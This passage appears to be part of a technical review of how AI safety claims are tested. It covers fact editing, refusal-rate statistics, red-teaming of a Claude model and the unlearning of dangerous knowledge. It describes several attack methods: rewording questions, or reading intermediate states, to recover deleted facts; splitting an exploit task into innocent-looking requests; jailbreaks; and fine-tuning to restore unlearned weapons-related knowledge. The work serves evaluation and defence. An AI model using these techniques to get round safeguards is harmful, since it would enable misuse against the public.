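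One attack, which needed only API access, reworded each question automatically and sampled the model's replies. It recovered up to 29% of the deleted answers. A second attack used access to the weights to read the model's intermediate states, where a deleted answer often becomes likely before later layers suppress it. This recovered up to 38% with 20 guesses and 18% with one. Neither attack involved fine-tuning. Against MEMIT on ZsRE, reading the intermediate states recovered 89%. Some of these successes may be luck, because 20 guesses at a country or a language cover many of the plausible answers.

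Patil and colleagues then designed edits that also scramble the intermediate predictions. On CounterFact, the best edit reduced the success rate of the two attacks on intermediate states to 2.4% or less, but rewording the question still worked 28% of the time. Someone with the weights can also reword questions, so they could still succeed at least 28% of the time. Including reworded questions in the edit didn't help unless the edit was so strong that it badly damaged the model's answers about neighbouring subjects.

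Later researchers have tried to undo edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the simple rank-one form of a ROME update to identify the edited layer from the weights. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes earlier work that reversed all the edits in a model at once, and develops a way to reverse only chosen ones. An attacker may not need to change the weights. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) presents a method for learning a reusable prompt that brings back the original facts. If the prompt is ordinary text, anyone with API access could use it once somebody has found it.

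Yoon and colleagues describe editing as overwriting behaviour, which doesn't remove the influence of the training data. The same distinction applies when developers try to remove whole areas of knowledge.

### Edits in realistic use

Even whether an edit appears to change its target fact depends heavily on the test. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) applied six editing methods to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. The edited models answered 38.5% of them correctly on average, and 58.5% with ROME, whereas the usual tests give success rates of around 96%.

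In the usual tests of an edit, the model predicts each token of the answer from the correct preceding tokens, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions. The tests also ignore anything past the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues had Llama-3-8B write its own answers after a ROME edit, the edit succeeded 95.4% of the time if they cut the answer off at the correct length, but only 47.8% if they let the model write until it stopped on its own. Edited models often gave the right answer and then kept repeating it or added something false.

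An edited model may also give the right answer through a shortcut. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests edited models on negated versions of the questions, where the new answer should be wrong. It concludes that most of the apparent success comes from steering the model towards particular words without changing its stored knowledge.

### Thousands of edits

Facts change often, so a developer who relies on editing will make many edits, and their side effects accumulate. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 edits made one at a time, models edited with ROME or MEMIT answered at most 0.2% of the edited questions correctly and failed to preserve most of their unrelated answers. GRACE, which stores edits in a separate module and leaves the original weights unchanged, preserved every unrelated answer, but models edited with it answered only about 2% of the edited questions correctly.

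*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the breakdown to drift in the weights. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the paper's upper bound on the drift grows in proportion to the number of edits. If each edit takes the earlier keys into account, as in the newer method AlphaEdit, the bound grows with the logarithm of that number. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 edits multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by only about 1.3. In practice, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed on Llama-3-8B-Instruct after about 2,000 edits, while computing all 10,000 edits jointly still worked.

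Their own method updates the weights one edit at a time but is designed to give the same result as a joint calculation, which keeps the bound constant. On Qwen3-8B, its success rate on CounterFact was still 91.3% after 10,000 edits. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% after 1,000 edits to 70.5% after 10,000. But only 49% of the edits carried over to paraphrases, and the score for preserving unrelated answers was 8.8%. That score is hardly evidence that the edits changed only the intended outputs, although strict scores of this kind can be low before any editing.

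Other recent methods also tolerate many more edits than ROME. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links a model's general abilities to the directions in which its weight matrices stretch inputs most. Repeated edits gradually disrupt these directions, and a method that protects them largely preserved general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits. *HiEdit* (2026), which learns which layers to edit for each fact, also reports strong general performance after 20,000 edits.

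Standard editing scores can miss severe damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, tested five combinations of model and method. After 1,000 edits, three had fallen to about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. Edit success was still 100%, and neighbourhood scores looked normal.

Editing can also make a model worse at answering questions from documents without changing its MMLU score. One cautious form of fine-tuning left accuracy on MMLU at exactly 62.75%. Anand tested the same model on questions about unedited facts, giving it a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each question. Its accuracy fell from 59% before editing to 47% after. The test was deliberately hard, and real searches seldom return such conflicting documents.

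The size of the weight change doesn't explain the harm. Anand added random noise of the same size to the same layers and measured how often each model made mistakes on the decisions it was most confident about. On this measure, the edits did about twenty times as much harm as the noise.

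## Refusal rates and test scores of a model behind an API

A tester measures a model's refusal rate by sending it harmful prompts and calculating the percentage it refuses. Like the standard scores for edited models, this rate covers only a small set of prompts, but the tester can use statistics to determine how much it shows about other prompts.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from a huge collection of harmful requests, and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate on the collection is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000. This is about 5% at p = 0.1%, and smaller at higher failure rates. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. More generally, n trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

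A failure rate of 0.1% allows around ten failures in 10,000 tries. At that rate, someone who keeps drawing prompts from the same collection would have a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer within 1,000 tries, and a 95% chance within 3,000. The tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure to lower the upper limit on the failure rate to one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that the grader recognises every failure. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 requests each worded 30 ways, they may provide only as much evidence as 100 independent trials, which would raise the limit to about 3%. If an automatic grader misses half of all harmful answers, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

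A bigger problem is that attackers don't choose prompts at random. If a prompt makes up one millionth of the collection and always gets a harmful answer, a random test of 3,000 prompts has only a 0.3% chance of including it, and it adds almost nothing to the average failure rate. But an attacker who finds that prompt will succeed every time they use it.

### A formal guarantee on outputs

Alkhatib and colleagues have turned their proposal for guaranteed limits on outputs into a formal definition. The developer chooses a function a that compares the model's answer with the truth and returns either 1 or 0. The model then satisfies (α, β)-output control if

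P_r(a = 1) ≥ 1 − α and P_f(a = 0) ≥ β

where P_r is the probability on inputs like those in the retain set, and P_f the probability on inputs like those in the forget set.

For the bank's chatbot, a could be 1 when the answer contains the correct account information. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.99, the chatbot must answer at least 95% of customers' questions about their own accounts correctly, and may reveal the balance in at most 1% of requests about somebody else's account. The definition fits toxicity less well, although Alkhatib and colleagues suggest using it for that too. If a = 1 meant that an answer was harmless, the second condition would require the model to give harmful answers on the forget set, so the developer would have to reverse that condition.

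To certify the second condition, the bank needs a calibration set, a sample of forbidden requests that it did not use to build the chatbot. If the set has 299 requests and the chatbot reveals no balance in response to any of them, the bank can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is at most 1%. With 3,000 requests, it could make the same claim with up to 20 leaks.

Alkhatib and colleagues recommend a framework called learn-then-test, which also lets a developer use the calibration set to choose a setting, such as the strictness of a filter. A bank that tries ten settings has ten chances to pass by luck, so it must require more confidence for each one. A simple correction is to require 99.5%, which reduces the tolerable number of leaks from 20 to 16.

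Conformal prediction also gives such a guarantee. The model returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Suppose a developer wants 95% and has 99 labelled calibration images. Each image's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so higher scores mean worse predictions. For a new image, the model returns every label whose score is no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score.

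This works because the new image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores. The set misses the right label only if the new score is among the five highest, which happens at most 5% of the time. This holds for any model as long as the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the calibration images and the new image would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from one source meet this condition.

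Conformal unlearning requires the prediction set to contain the right label for at least a share 1 − α of retained inputs and to omit it for at least a share β of forgotten ones. A developer could try to meet the second requirement by returning an empty set for any input that resembles the forgotten ones, but Alkhatib and colleagues point out that this would show an observer which inputs the model was meant to forget. They also acknowledge that the work introducing conformal unlearning gave no certified procedure for achieving it.

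### Why adversarial prompts break the guarantee

An attacker who looks for inputs on which the model does badly breaks exchangeability. The new input no longer has an equal chance of taking any place in the ranking, because the attacker has chosen it for its high score. The bank's 1% doesn't hold for such inputs, because it covers requests like those in the calibration set.

Alkhatib and colleagues consider this limitation substantive but manageable. They cite newer versions of conformal prediction that allow deployed inputs to differ from the calibration data, which help when a developer can estimate or limit the difference. For example, if no prompt is more than 50 times as likely in real use as in the test, a failure rate of 0.1% in the test means at most 5% in use. This could cover a bank whose customers start asking different questions. The methods help much less against attackers. If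 an attacker keeps repeating a prompt that was one in a million in the test, the factor is a million and the limit is useless.

Rare failures can also lie close to almost every input. Hsu and colleagues use the isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that limits how slowly a region can grow as its boundary moves outwards, to study how disagreements between an unlearned and a retrained model spread to slightly altered images. The theorem also applies to failures. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and that a model fails on 0.1% of them. At least 99.9% of all inputs then lie within about 0.11 of a failure. Real images and prompts are not spread evenly, so this is only an illustration, but it helps explain how an attacker can find failures when random sampling finds none.

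Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a behaviour in it that no feasible test of its outputs would find.

### What the provider can do

A behaviour-level claim can still be suitable for an attacker who uses an API, because the provider controls everything around the model. The provider can filter prompts and answers, watch for suspicious use, limit the number of attempts and fix weaknesses after somebody finds them. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the provider closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, the attacker has a 2% chance of succeeding before losing the account. An attacker with 100 accounts has an 86% chance, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get.

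A refusal rate or test score measured through an API describes the whole service, and this can differ greatly from a claim about the model alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users and has some of these safeguards relaxed.

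Anthropic tested the model through the API with no added instructions, and again with its consumer chat service's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic left out the live filters in both cases.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | Chat service's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
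| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |
| Harmless answers to harmful requests, child safety only | 99.90% | 99.98% |
| Appropriate behaviour throughout a long conversation, child safety only | 84% | 100% |

The system prompt reduced Fable 5.1's rate of harmful answers from 5.33% to 0.47%, a factor of about eleven, without changing the model's weights. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lowest harmless rate of the five Claude models tested, but with one it was practically level with the best. A refusal rate therefore describes a model together with its system prompt, and a business that builds on the bare API cannot assume that the chat service's rate applies to its product.

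The child-safety results also show how much the choice of prompts matters. The bare model handled 99.90% of single requests well, but scored 84% when a simulated user steered it towards harm over many messages. The two tests use different grading rules, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect. Anthropic deliberately graded single requests strictly. Many of the answers it counted as harmful refused the request but then gave related practical details.

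The filters make an even larger difference in cybersecurity. A small detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that seems related to hacking to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. The filters triggered throughout Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so Anthropic judges that Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks. With the safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on known flaws in an old version of Firefox. A low hacking score for Fable would therefore be very misleading about the weights, even though it would describe the service correctly.

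Filters also block some harmless requests from honest users. Anthropic says it sets a "safety margin", so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. A larger margin catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at the launch of the earlier Fable 5.

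### What red-teaming adds

Random prompts are a poor test of how a system handles deliberate attacks, so developers also pay people to attack their systems, a practice called red-teaming. The firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce working exploits for publicly documented flaws. Anthropic reports that the testers got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that overrides the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request.

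The testers reported 11 possible breaches, one of which involved work that Anthropic's policy allowed. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational and never showed Fable 5.1 the overall aim. Four of these attempts ended in an exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. In three, that model assembled the exploit from material Fable provided, and in the fourth it wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, though the card reports no test of this.

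Those four cases show a limit of refusal rates as a measure. The policy allowed every request that Fable 5.1 answered, so a test that grades one answer at a time would have found nothing wrong. A provider can look for patterns across a user's conversations, but it cannot see what the user does with another company's model.

Two other firms had similar results. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, whose answers have both good and bad uses. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

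The 3/n rule does not apply here because the 6,500 requests were not random trials. The testers chose each prompt in light of earlier answers, and no formula can turn such results into a limit on what the next attacker will achieve. The results are evidence of how much effort an attack would take. Skilled people tried for 74 hours and failed, which suggests that an attacker of similar skill would need more time or a better idea.

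The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures safeguards by the effort needed to break them. The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times longer on one model than on another released six months earlier. The comparison covers only two models and one type of misuse, and the institute says that the increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request. The result suggests that providers can make jailbreaks much harder to find, but a claim that none exist would have been false for every system tested.

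When someone finds an attack, the provider can deploy a fix for every user of the API at once. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and a jailbreak technique then prompted US export controls. The model came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). If 1% of attempts still get through, a persistent attacker will soon succeed unless the provider also limits attempts.

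### Which model the API is running

A test result for a service no longer applies if the provider starts serving a different model. Providers often announce these changes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared ten weeks after the system card for version 5.1, and the card's refusal rates don't apply to the new models.

A provider may also change the model without telling anyone. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, and they can save money by rounding the weights to fewer bits or serving a smaller model. Unannounced changes matter for safety because rounding can bring back knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, and fine-tuning can remove refusals. A customer who can only send prompts has to detect the change from the answers.

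Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem of deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. The customer collects answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the weights, using the same prompts and settings. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then calculates

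average agreement within the API's answers + average agreement within the reference answers − 2 × average agreement between the two groups

If two answers from the same source agree at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different sources agree at only 10, the result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If both sources run the same model, the result should be close to zero. To find out how large the result could be by chance, the researchers repeat the calculation many times with both samples drawn from the reference model.

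The test used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with an average of ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its median detection rate was 77.4% across models with rounded weights or a hidden watermark in their outputs. It was much weaker at detecting weights stored in 16 bits instead of 32. It always detected a swap to an unrelated model, but detected swaps between some similar Llama models only about three-quarters of the time.

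The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time in Llama-3 8B's writing about Wikipedia topics, after just 42 training steps on computer code. This agrees with the finding from fact editing that changes to a model are hard to confine to their intended subject.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Testing each service cost less than $1. The answers from 11 services had a different distribution from those produced by the weights Meta had released. At a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone would produce only one or two such results. Some services were further from the official weights than a different model would have been. The test doesn't show what caused a difference or whether it made the model less safe.

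Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test misses about a quarter of typical changes at this sample size, and a model could match the reference on Wikipedia passages while answering harmful requests differently. Outsiders don't have the weights of closed models, but they can compare the API's answers with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but not whether the original model was the advertised one.

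*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Its test therefore uses ordinary prompts and takes one API answer to each. The customer generates several answers to the same prompt from the trusted weights, scores them along with the API's answer, and checks where the API's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to take any rank, by the same reasoning as in conformal prediction, so its ranks should be spread roughly evenly over many prompts.

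Honest providers also differ in harmless ways, such as the software they use or how randomly they pick tokens. *API-TAIL* (2026) adjusts for that randomness before it counts how many answers are suspiciously unlikely under the reference model, and sets its threshold to allow for a range of legitimate settings. It also cites work showing that a provider can fake the fingerprints some other methods use to identify a model.

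*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines providers that send only a random part of their traffic to a cheaper model, or that evade benchmark tests. It concludes that substitution is hard to detect from outputs alone, and discusses an alternative called trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can give customers cryptographic evidence of the software and data loaded in them. A provider could use them to prove the parameter-level claim that it has loaded a particular set of weights, and customers could then rely on behaviour tests of those weights. Cai and colleagues note that the approach involves trade-offs between security and speed, and that providers would have to agree to adopt it.

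## Unlearning dangerous knowledge

A developer who plans to publish a model or worries about theft cannot rely on filters and account limits, so they may want a model that doesn't know how to build a weapon. Researchers have looked for ways to remove such knowledge from a finished model without retraining it. Unlearning here means removing knowledge, not the influence of particular training examples. Nobody can list every text a model learned virology from, so the forget set, the text used to target the knowledge for removal, is only a sample of writing on the subject.

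### The WMDP test and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and a method for lowering a model's score on it. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so a model that knows none of the answers scores about 25%. Unlearning should bring the score close to that level without lowering the score on general tests such as MMLU.

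The method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), works on a model's activations, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, then trains the model to minimise

‖h(x) − cu‖² + α‖h(z) − h₀(z)‖²

where x is a text on a dangerous subject and z is a harmless one. The activations of the model in training are h, and those of the original model are h₀. The number c sets how long the random target is, and α sets how much the harmless texts count. The first term replaces the activations on dangerous texts with a meaningless signal, so the later layers have nothing useful to work with. The second term keeps the activations on harmless texts as they were.

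RMU can bring WMDP scores close to chance, but this formula doesn't require removing facts from the weights that store them. A model could meet the target perfectly by keeping all its knowledge and scrambling its activations whenever a dangerous subject comes up. Later tests suggest that something like this happens. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model regained 27 percentage points on the biology and cybersecurity questions when the researchers fine-tuned it after RMU. Attackers with only API access may also be able to recover harmful information, since people have extracted it from RMU models with handwritten jailbreaks.

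### Testing on facts the attacker doesn't supply

Recovery after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the knowledge was still in the weights. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on the dates of 100 historical events and the model then gives those dates correctly, the attacker may have taught it the dates. Fast relearning is some evidence that the knowledge remained, but it is hard to set a threshold because a model that never knew the dates might also learn them quickly.

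Slow relearning is also ambiguous evidence that a model has lost knowledge. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) add up a model's excess error on the forget set during relearning, and treat a large total as a sign that the data no longer influences the model. For bowl-shaped losses, they prove that this total is at most the model's initial excess error multiplied by a condition number. The condition number is the ratio between the loss's largest and smallest curvature, and a high one slows gradient descent regardless of what information the model contains. An unlearning method could therefore do well on this measure by making the model hard to train. In *UNO* (2025), image generators that had unlearned a class of handwritten digits resisted relearning even more than a model retrained without that class. They can't have contained less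 information about the digits than a model that was never trained on them, so their extra resistance must have had another cause.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a definition of removal that doesn't involve speed. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model trained in that world would have somewhat different weights. Unlearning has removed the date if the weights after unlearning would have had the same distribution in both worlds. In symbols,

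I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, Y is the correct answer, and I is mutual information. This is a parameter-level claim about a procedure, and it applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

To test whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model's weights, Deeb and Roger make a model unlearn a set of facts, then split the facts at random into two groups. They fine-tune the model on one group and test it on the other. If the facts are independent, the first group gives no information about the second, so any accuracy above chance must come from knowledge that was still in the weights. The fine-tuning only reverses the model's general tendency to suppress facts of this kind.

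Their main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three collections of facts from its pre-training: the years of major events, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP with overlapping questions removed. For each collection, they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157 others. For unlearning, they tried RMU, gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%.

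After fine-tuning, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This ratio slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model that only guesses also gets some questions right. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions. An unlearned model at 88% of that scores about 53%, so it has regained 28 of the 35 points above chance, or 79%. Unlearning had left most of the knowledge in the models, and stronger unlearning didn't help much. Even after RMU strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%, fine-tuning recovered most of the years.

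The argument holds only if the two groups of facts are independent. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented people and random birth years. A model that had never seen any of these facts reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the test group after fine-tuning on the others, which is close to guessing. They had no such control for the WMDP questions, where knowing one answer might help a little with another.

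The results also differed between the real facts and the invented birthdays, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. After the model unlearned the birthdays, the attack recovered less than 35% of the accuracy for two of the three methods, but most of it for RMU. Knowledge from brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pre-training. If so, benchmarks like TOFU, which teach a model facts about fictitious authors and then unlearn them, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for dangerous knowledge.

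Deeb and Roger's test can show that knowledge remains in a model, but it can't show that the knowledge is gone. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different way, training the model to reveal some facts might not reveal the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to create this situation by teaching a model the birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearning some of them while changing only the second half. This left the layers where the model had learned the birthdays untouched. They also had the model keep other birthdays from the same collection, so that it would have to hide particular people's birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning quickly brought it back to 83%. A developer who deliberately trained a model to reveal the facts only when given a password might still pass the test while all the facts remained in the weights.

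An attacker may be able to restore unlearned knowledge without any of the original material. Several groups have done so by fine-tuning on a few examples that seem unrelated to it. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, applied RMU to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lowered its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 47.9%. Fine-tuning on harmless retained data alone raised the score to 55.2%, reversing about 70% of the drop. A customer who adapts an open model to an innocent task could accidentally undo its unlearning.

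### Equal outputs from different representations

The toy model with weights a, b and c showed that two models can have identical outputs but different weights. For unlearning, it matters whether that difference includes the material the model was meant to forget. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) divide a classifier into a part that turns the input into an internal representation and a last layer that turns the representation into an output. They prove that an unlearned model can match a retrained model's output on every training example even when their representations differ.

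For example, suppose each input has two features, s and t, and only the forgotten material involves t. The retrained model never learned to compute t, so it represents the input as (s, 0). The unlearned model still computes t and represents the input as (s, t). Both models have last-layer weights (1, 0), so both output s on every input, and no test of their outputs can distinguish them.

The theorem alone is weak evidence of a problem, because harmless differences also satisfy it. For example, swapping two neurons changes the representation without adding any knowledge. Yong and colleagues therefore measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is unaffected by reordering neurons. They unlearned one class of CIFAR-10 images by several methods and compared the resulting models with models retrained without that class. They then fine-tuned each model on five images from the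 forgotten class until it recognised at least 90% of new images from that class.

| Model | Similarity to retrained models on forgotten images | Runs that recovered | Passes through the five images | Accuracy on the other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.80 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.60 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
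| SCRUB | 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

All four unlearned models had almost no accuracy on the forgotten class before the attack. SSD and POUR-D then recovered it faster than the retrained models and with less damage to the other classes, which suggests that they had kept something useful. SCRUB also recovered it, but had 0% accuracy on every other class, so it was probably labelling everything as the forgotten class. Amnesiac never recovered it, even though its representations were the least similar to those of the retrained models. A difference in representations therefore shows that an unlearned model differs from a retrained one, but not that it still holds the forgotten knowledge.

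Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, ask whether two models that agree on their outputs will still agree after further training. In the example with s and t, both models output 1 on the input (1, 1). If an attacker then trains each model's last layer on that input towards an output of 2, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.5, one step changes the retrained model's last-layer weights to (1.5, 0) and the unlearned model's to (1.5, 0.5). On the input (0, 1), the retrained model still outputs 0, but the unlearned model now outputs 0.5. The unlearned model has begun to respond to forgotten material that the attacker never supplied, much as Deeb and Roger's models did.

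Dolgova and colleagues prove a general version. If the dot product of the internal representations of every pair of inputs is the same in both models, the models still agree after a step of last-layer training on any one input. If any of these products differ, a step on at least one input breaks the agreement, provided that each input gives a nonzero gradient. Reordering neurons doesn't change the dot products, so harmless differences of this kind don't affect the comparison. The result covers only last-layer training, but an attacker who has the weights can train every layer.

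One study tested eight unlearning methods by using each to make a small image network forget a fifth of its training data, and compared the results with a network retrained without that data. Each network was then frozen and given a new last layer, which was trained to recognise flowers. The retrained network reached 90.3% accuracy, and the unlearned ones ranged from 75.5% to 89.7%. The most accurate unlearned network only matched the original network's accuracy, and its representations were almost as close to the retrained network's as the original's were, so unlearning may have changed it very little. In general, unlearned networks that lacked more of the retrained network's features did worse on flowers. Mismatches with the retrained network on the forgotten data also predicted how far an unlearned network would diverge from it during relearning, and correcting them usually brought the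 two closer.

Some of these mismatches arise because retraining can produce features that the original model never had. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case in which a simple shortcut predicts every label, while a second pattern agrees with the label in the retain set and contradicts it in the forget set. With 99 retained examples and one forgotten example, the pattern has strength 0.01 in each retained example and 0.99 in the forgotten one, so its effects cancel and the original model ignores it. A model retrained without the forgotten example learns the pattern because it now helps predict the label. An unlearning method that only removes features cannot reproduce the retrained model. For dangerous knowledge, however, lacking a feature that retraining would have added mainly makes the model less useful, and the security risk comes from features that should have been removed but remain.

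### Training a model to imitate one that never knew

The unlearned models in these experiments match a retrained model only roughly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) removed the uncertainty this creates by training a model to copy the outputs of one that had never seen the unwanted data. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge so that they could train every model themselves.

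In one setting, the unwanted ability was Korean. The original model had 100 million weights and was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. A second model, which Lee and colleagues call the oracle, had the same architecture but was trained only on the English. In the other setting, a model with 300 million weights learned arithmetic, and the unwanted ability was multiplication and division.

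They then made two students, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. They trained both to match the oracle's output probabilities on wanted and unwanted text until the KL divergence from the oracle was close to zero. By any ordinary test, the first student had now unlearned Korean about as well as a model can.

Finally, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps (about 8 million tokens). They tried ten learning rates and used whichever was best for the attacker at each point. The student that started from the original weights relearned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights relearned it at about the same speed as the oracle. The pattern was the same for arithmetic.

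This is stronger evidence than fast relearning alone, because the oracle provides the missing baseline and the two students had almost the same outputs despite starting from different weights. The random student's weights depend only on the training texts, the oracle's outputs and some random numbers, none of which contains what the original model had learned of Korean. The other student started with all of that knowledge, and learning to match the oracle's outputs didn't remove it. So even a nearly perfect behaviour-level match with the retrained model doesn't protect against someone who can fine-tune the weights.

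### Distillation into fresh weights

A developer who had such an oracle would release it, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with something a developer can make, the original model after ordinary unlearning. They suppressed the model's ability in either Korean or multiplication and division, using one of three methods: RMU, gradient ascent with training on the retain set, or MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens when given unwanted material. They then trained a randomly initialised student to imitate the result.

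MaxEnt reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. The suppressed model quickly relearned multiplication and division under fine-tuning, but a student trained to copy its behaviour relearned them far more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained only on filtered data. RMU worked less well in arithmetic. It left accuracy at 7% on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, and the student that copied this weaker behaviour was less resistant to relearning.

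The method's one practical advantage over filtering the pre-training data is that it needs far fewer labels. Filtering requires a developer to sort all of the data into wanted and unwanted text, whereas unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of it, and the distillation step uses unlabelled text. But the student goes through as many training steps as the original model did, so the developer has to do the equivalent of pre-training twice.

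To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the suppressed model instead of starting from nothing. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), has three steps.

1. It suppresses the unwanted ability by an ordinary unlearning method.
2. It makes a damaged copy of the suppressed model, with the weights θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN, where N is random noise.
3. It trains the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model until it has recovered at least 95% of that model's performance on wanted tasks, or has gone once through the pre-training data.

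The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 combined with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.212. At α = 0 the weights don't change, and at α = β = 1 the copy is a fresh random network.

More damage made the models more resistant, but they then took more training to repair. For Korean, even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. At α = 0.6, repair took around 35% of the pre-training data for the language model and 20% for the arithmetic model. At its strongest setting, UNDO made models as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60–80% of the computation. That is in addition to the computation already spent on training the original model. The extra computation is small only for developers who were going to distil the model anyway,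 as many do to get a smaller version that is cheaper to run.

Results on actual dangerous knowledge are more modest. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on several data mixtures, including the forget set itself. UNDO made the model more resistant than MaxEnt or RMU alone on the biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP. However, it also lowered the model's MMLU score by about 5 points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability.

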